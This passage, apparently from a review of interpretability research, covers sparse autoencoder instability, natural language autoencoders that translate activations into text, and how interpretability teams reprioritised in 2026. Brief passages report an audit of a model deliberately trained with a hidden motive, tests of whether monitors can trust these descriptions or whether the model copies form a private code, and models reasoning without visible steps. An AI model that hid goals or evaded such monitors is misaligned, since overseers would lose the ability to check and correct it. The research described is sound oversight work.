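Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared across seeds. The pattern held for three language models and several types of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, which many recent studies use, were less stable than those trained with the sparsity penalty, even at equal sparsity.

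By Nelson and colleagues' definition, most of these latents are not statistically identifiable, but their names may still be accurate. One run could have a single latent for protests, and another could have separate latents for strikes, marches and petitions, each with a high score. So the list of latents can't be read as a complete inventory of the concepts the model uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating it as a useful way of dividing up the activations.

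*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a formula for the best solution a standard sparse autoencoder can reach. It finds that the autoencoder cannot fully recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse, because some features come out too weak and others vanish.

The earlier example with two neurons shows how overlap can cause this. Suppose a simple encoder measures how far the activations extend along each direction and sets negative values to zero. If only the first concept is present, at strength 2, the encoder correctly returns 2, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts both have strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73) and the encoder returns 1, 1 and 0, so both values are half what they should be. If the first has strength 2 and the second strength 1, the activations are (1.5, 0.87) and the encoder returns 1.5, 0 and 0, so the second concept gets a value of 0 instead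 of 1. Doubling the encoder's output would correct the case with two equal concepts, but it would return 4 instead of 2 when the first concept is present alone.

The paper proposes a reweighted training objective that recovers more features when they are less sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a different training algorithm recovers all the true features, even when there are more features than neurons. The proof assumes that the activations follow a particular statistical model, but a real language model's activations may not.

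### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative evidence about sparse autoencoders but argue that it comes mostly from tasks in which the user already knows the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents did not outperform those that used the original activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept.

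These results are not surprising. The latents are computed from the activations, so they cannot hold more information about a concept than the activations do, and reconstruction loses some of it. Someone who wants to detect protests can also label examples of them directly.

Neither alternative helps someone who doesn't know which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder is useful in this situation because it lists candidates. Movva and colleagues used one to study which properties of a headline predict how many readers click on it, and which properties of a speech in the US Congress predict the speaker's party. Their method finds the latents that predict the outcome and names them. Latents from the headlines included economic inequality, how-to questions and cats. Those from the speeches included tax cuts for the wealthy, the national debt and complaints that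 Congress was doing nothing. Each of these latents gives a testable hypothesis, such as that one party complains about inaction more often.

The same approach can compare language models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an autoencoder on representations of words in context and the probabilities that different models assign to those words. A latent can then correspond to a narrow type of context in which one model predicts better than another, without anyone having to propose that context beforehand.

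Other researchers have used autoencoders to form hypotheses about how a model works internally. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. They found that at the end of the first line, the model already represented possible rhymes for the second line, such as "rabbit".

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher did not know it was the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher can understand "surprise" without suspecting that it affects clicks. The method removes the need to choose concepts in advance, but a person or model must still recognise them afterwards. Searching many candidates also produces false leads. If 1,000 latents had no relation to clicks, about 50 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level, so the hypotheses need checking on new data. One latent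 from the speeches responds to people named Katie or Kathryn, and a link between those names and a party might not hold after the next election.

### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to have a language model describe the activations directly, without a list of latents. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using automatically generated question-answer pairs. These pairs introduce concepts into the training.

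Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the answers with a reconstruction goal. One copy of a language model, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation vector h into a few paragraphs of English. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

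‖h − ĥ‖².

The text thus serves as the latent representation. In the models the team evaluated, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so readability has to come from elsewhere. Both copies start with what the original model learned from human writing, but when the team trained them without further preparation, the verbaliser produced nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of the text leading up to each token. After this step alone, the copies explained 30% to 40% of the variance. A penalty helped keep the text readable during the main training, and the style of the summaries persisted. The method is unsupervised in that nobody labels the activations, but it starts from what Claude Opus 4.5 included in its summaries.

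Several results suggest that the descriptions contain real information. For the same couplet, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote its second line. The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations changed the rhyme in about half the attempts. In another case, descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

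Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a test in which automated auditors had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with only other tools.

Individual claims in these descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check accuracy only for claims about the input text, since a claim about what the model was planning can't be checked against that text.

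In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training goal itself allows such errors, because a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly. For example, the name of the Korean chronicle misdescribes the passage but could direct the reconstructor to activations for Korean history.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this idea on one publicly released model. For each activation, the reconstructor worked from two competing descriptions, and the one that gave the closer reconstruction won. The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. It won only 60.2% of the time against versions of itself with one false claim, which is not clearly better than chance (50%), given a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points.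 Paraphrasing made little difference, which suggests that the two copies had not developed a private code.

The experiment is small, and it treats the verbaliser's text as the correct description, although such texts contain errors. It also covers only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. Still, it shows why good reconstruction is poor evidence for any single claim. Denamganaï suggests adding false alternatives to the training that the text has to rule out.

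A description can also be accurate but uninformative about the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that a verbaliser may simply reproduce the text near the token. The paper therefore examines models that have learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Different models receive the same user message, so a verbaliser that only rewrote that message could not reveal each model's secret word.

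In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that reconstruction. A reader can inspect the reconstruction to see which words an answer relies on.

### Late 2026

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to list everything a model represents. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. It had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority earlier that year.

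Other researchers doubt that language models need an autoencoder to separate their concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the original neurons are mostly readable. Cammarata counts the two directions of a neuron's activity separately and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these directions have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to newer models and better tools. The estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. If they hold up, researchers could use the neurons themselves as the network's axes, but would still have to label each one.

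Researchers are also improving direct readouts. The *Jacobian lens* uses the derivatives of a model's calculations to estimate which concepts an intermediate layer represents, and lists them as tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that fits separate derivatives to different clusters of activations and filters out spurious tokens. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

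In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team was now concentrating on safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. The team's long-term aim had been to decompose models into interpretable components and explain how they interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. Other methods have also become more urgent because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to check. Translating activations into text has been more successful. In May, Anthropic had considered its natural language autoencoders too computationally intensive for large-scale monitoring during training, since they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation. By December, the company was beginning to base production monitors on translation tools, although Lindsey reports that they are not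 yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.
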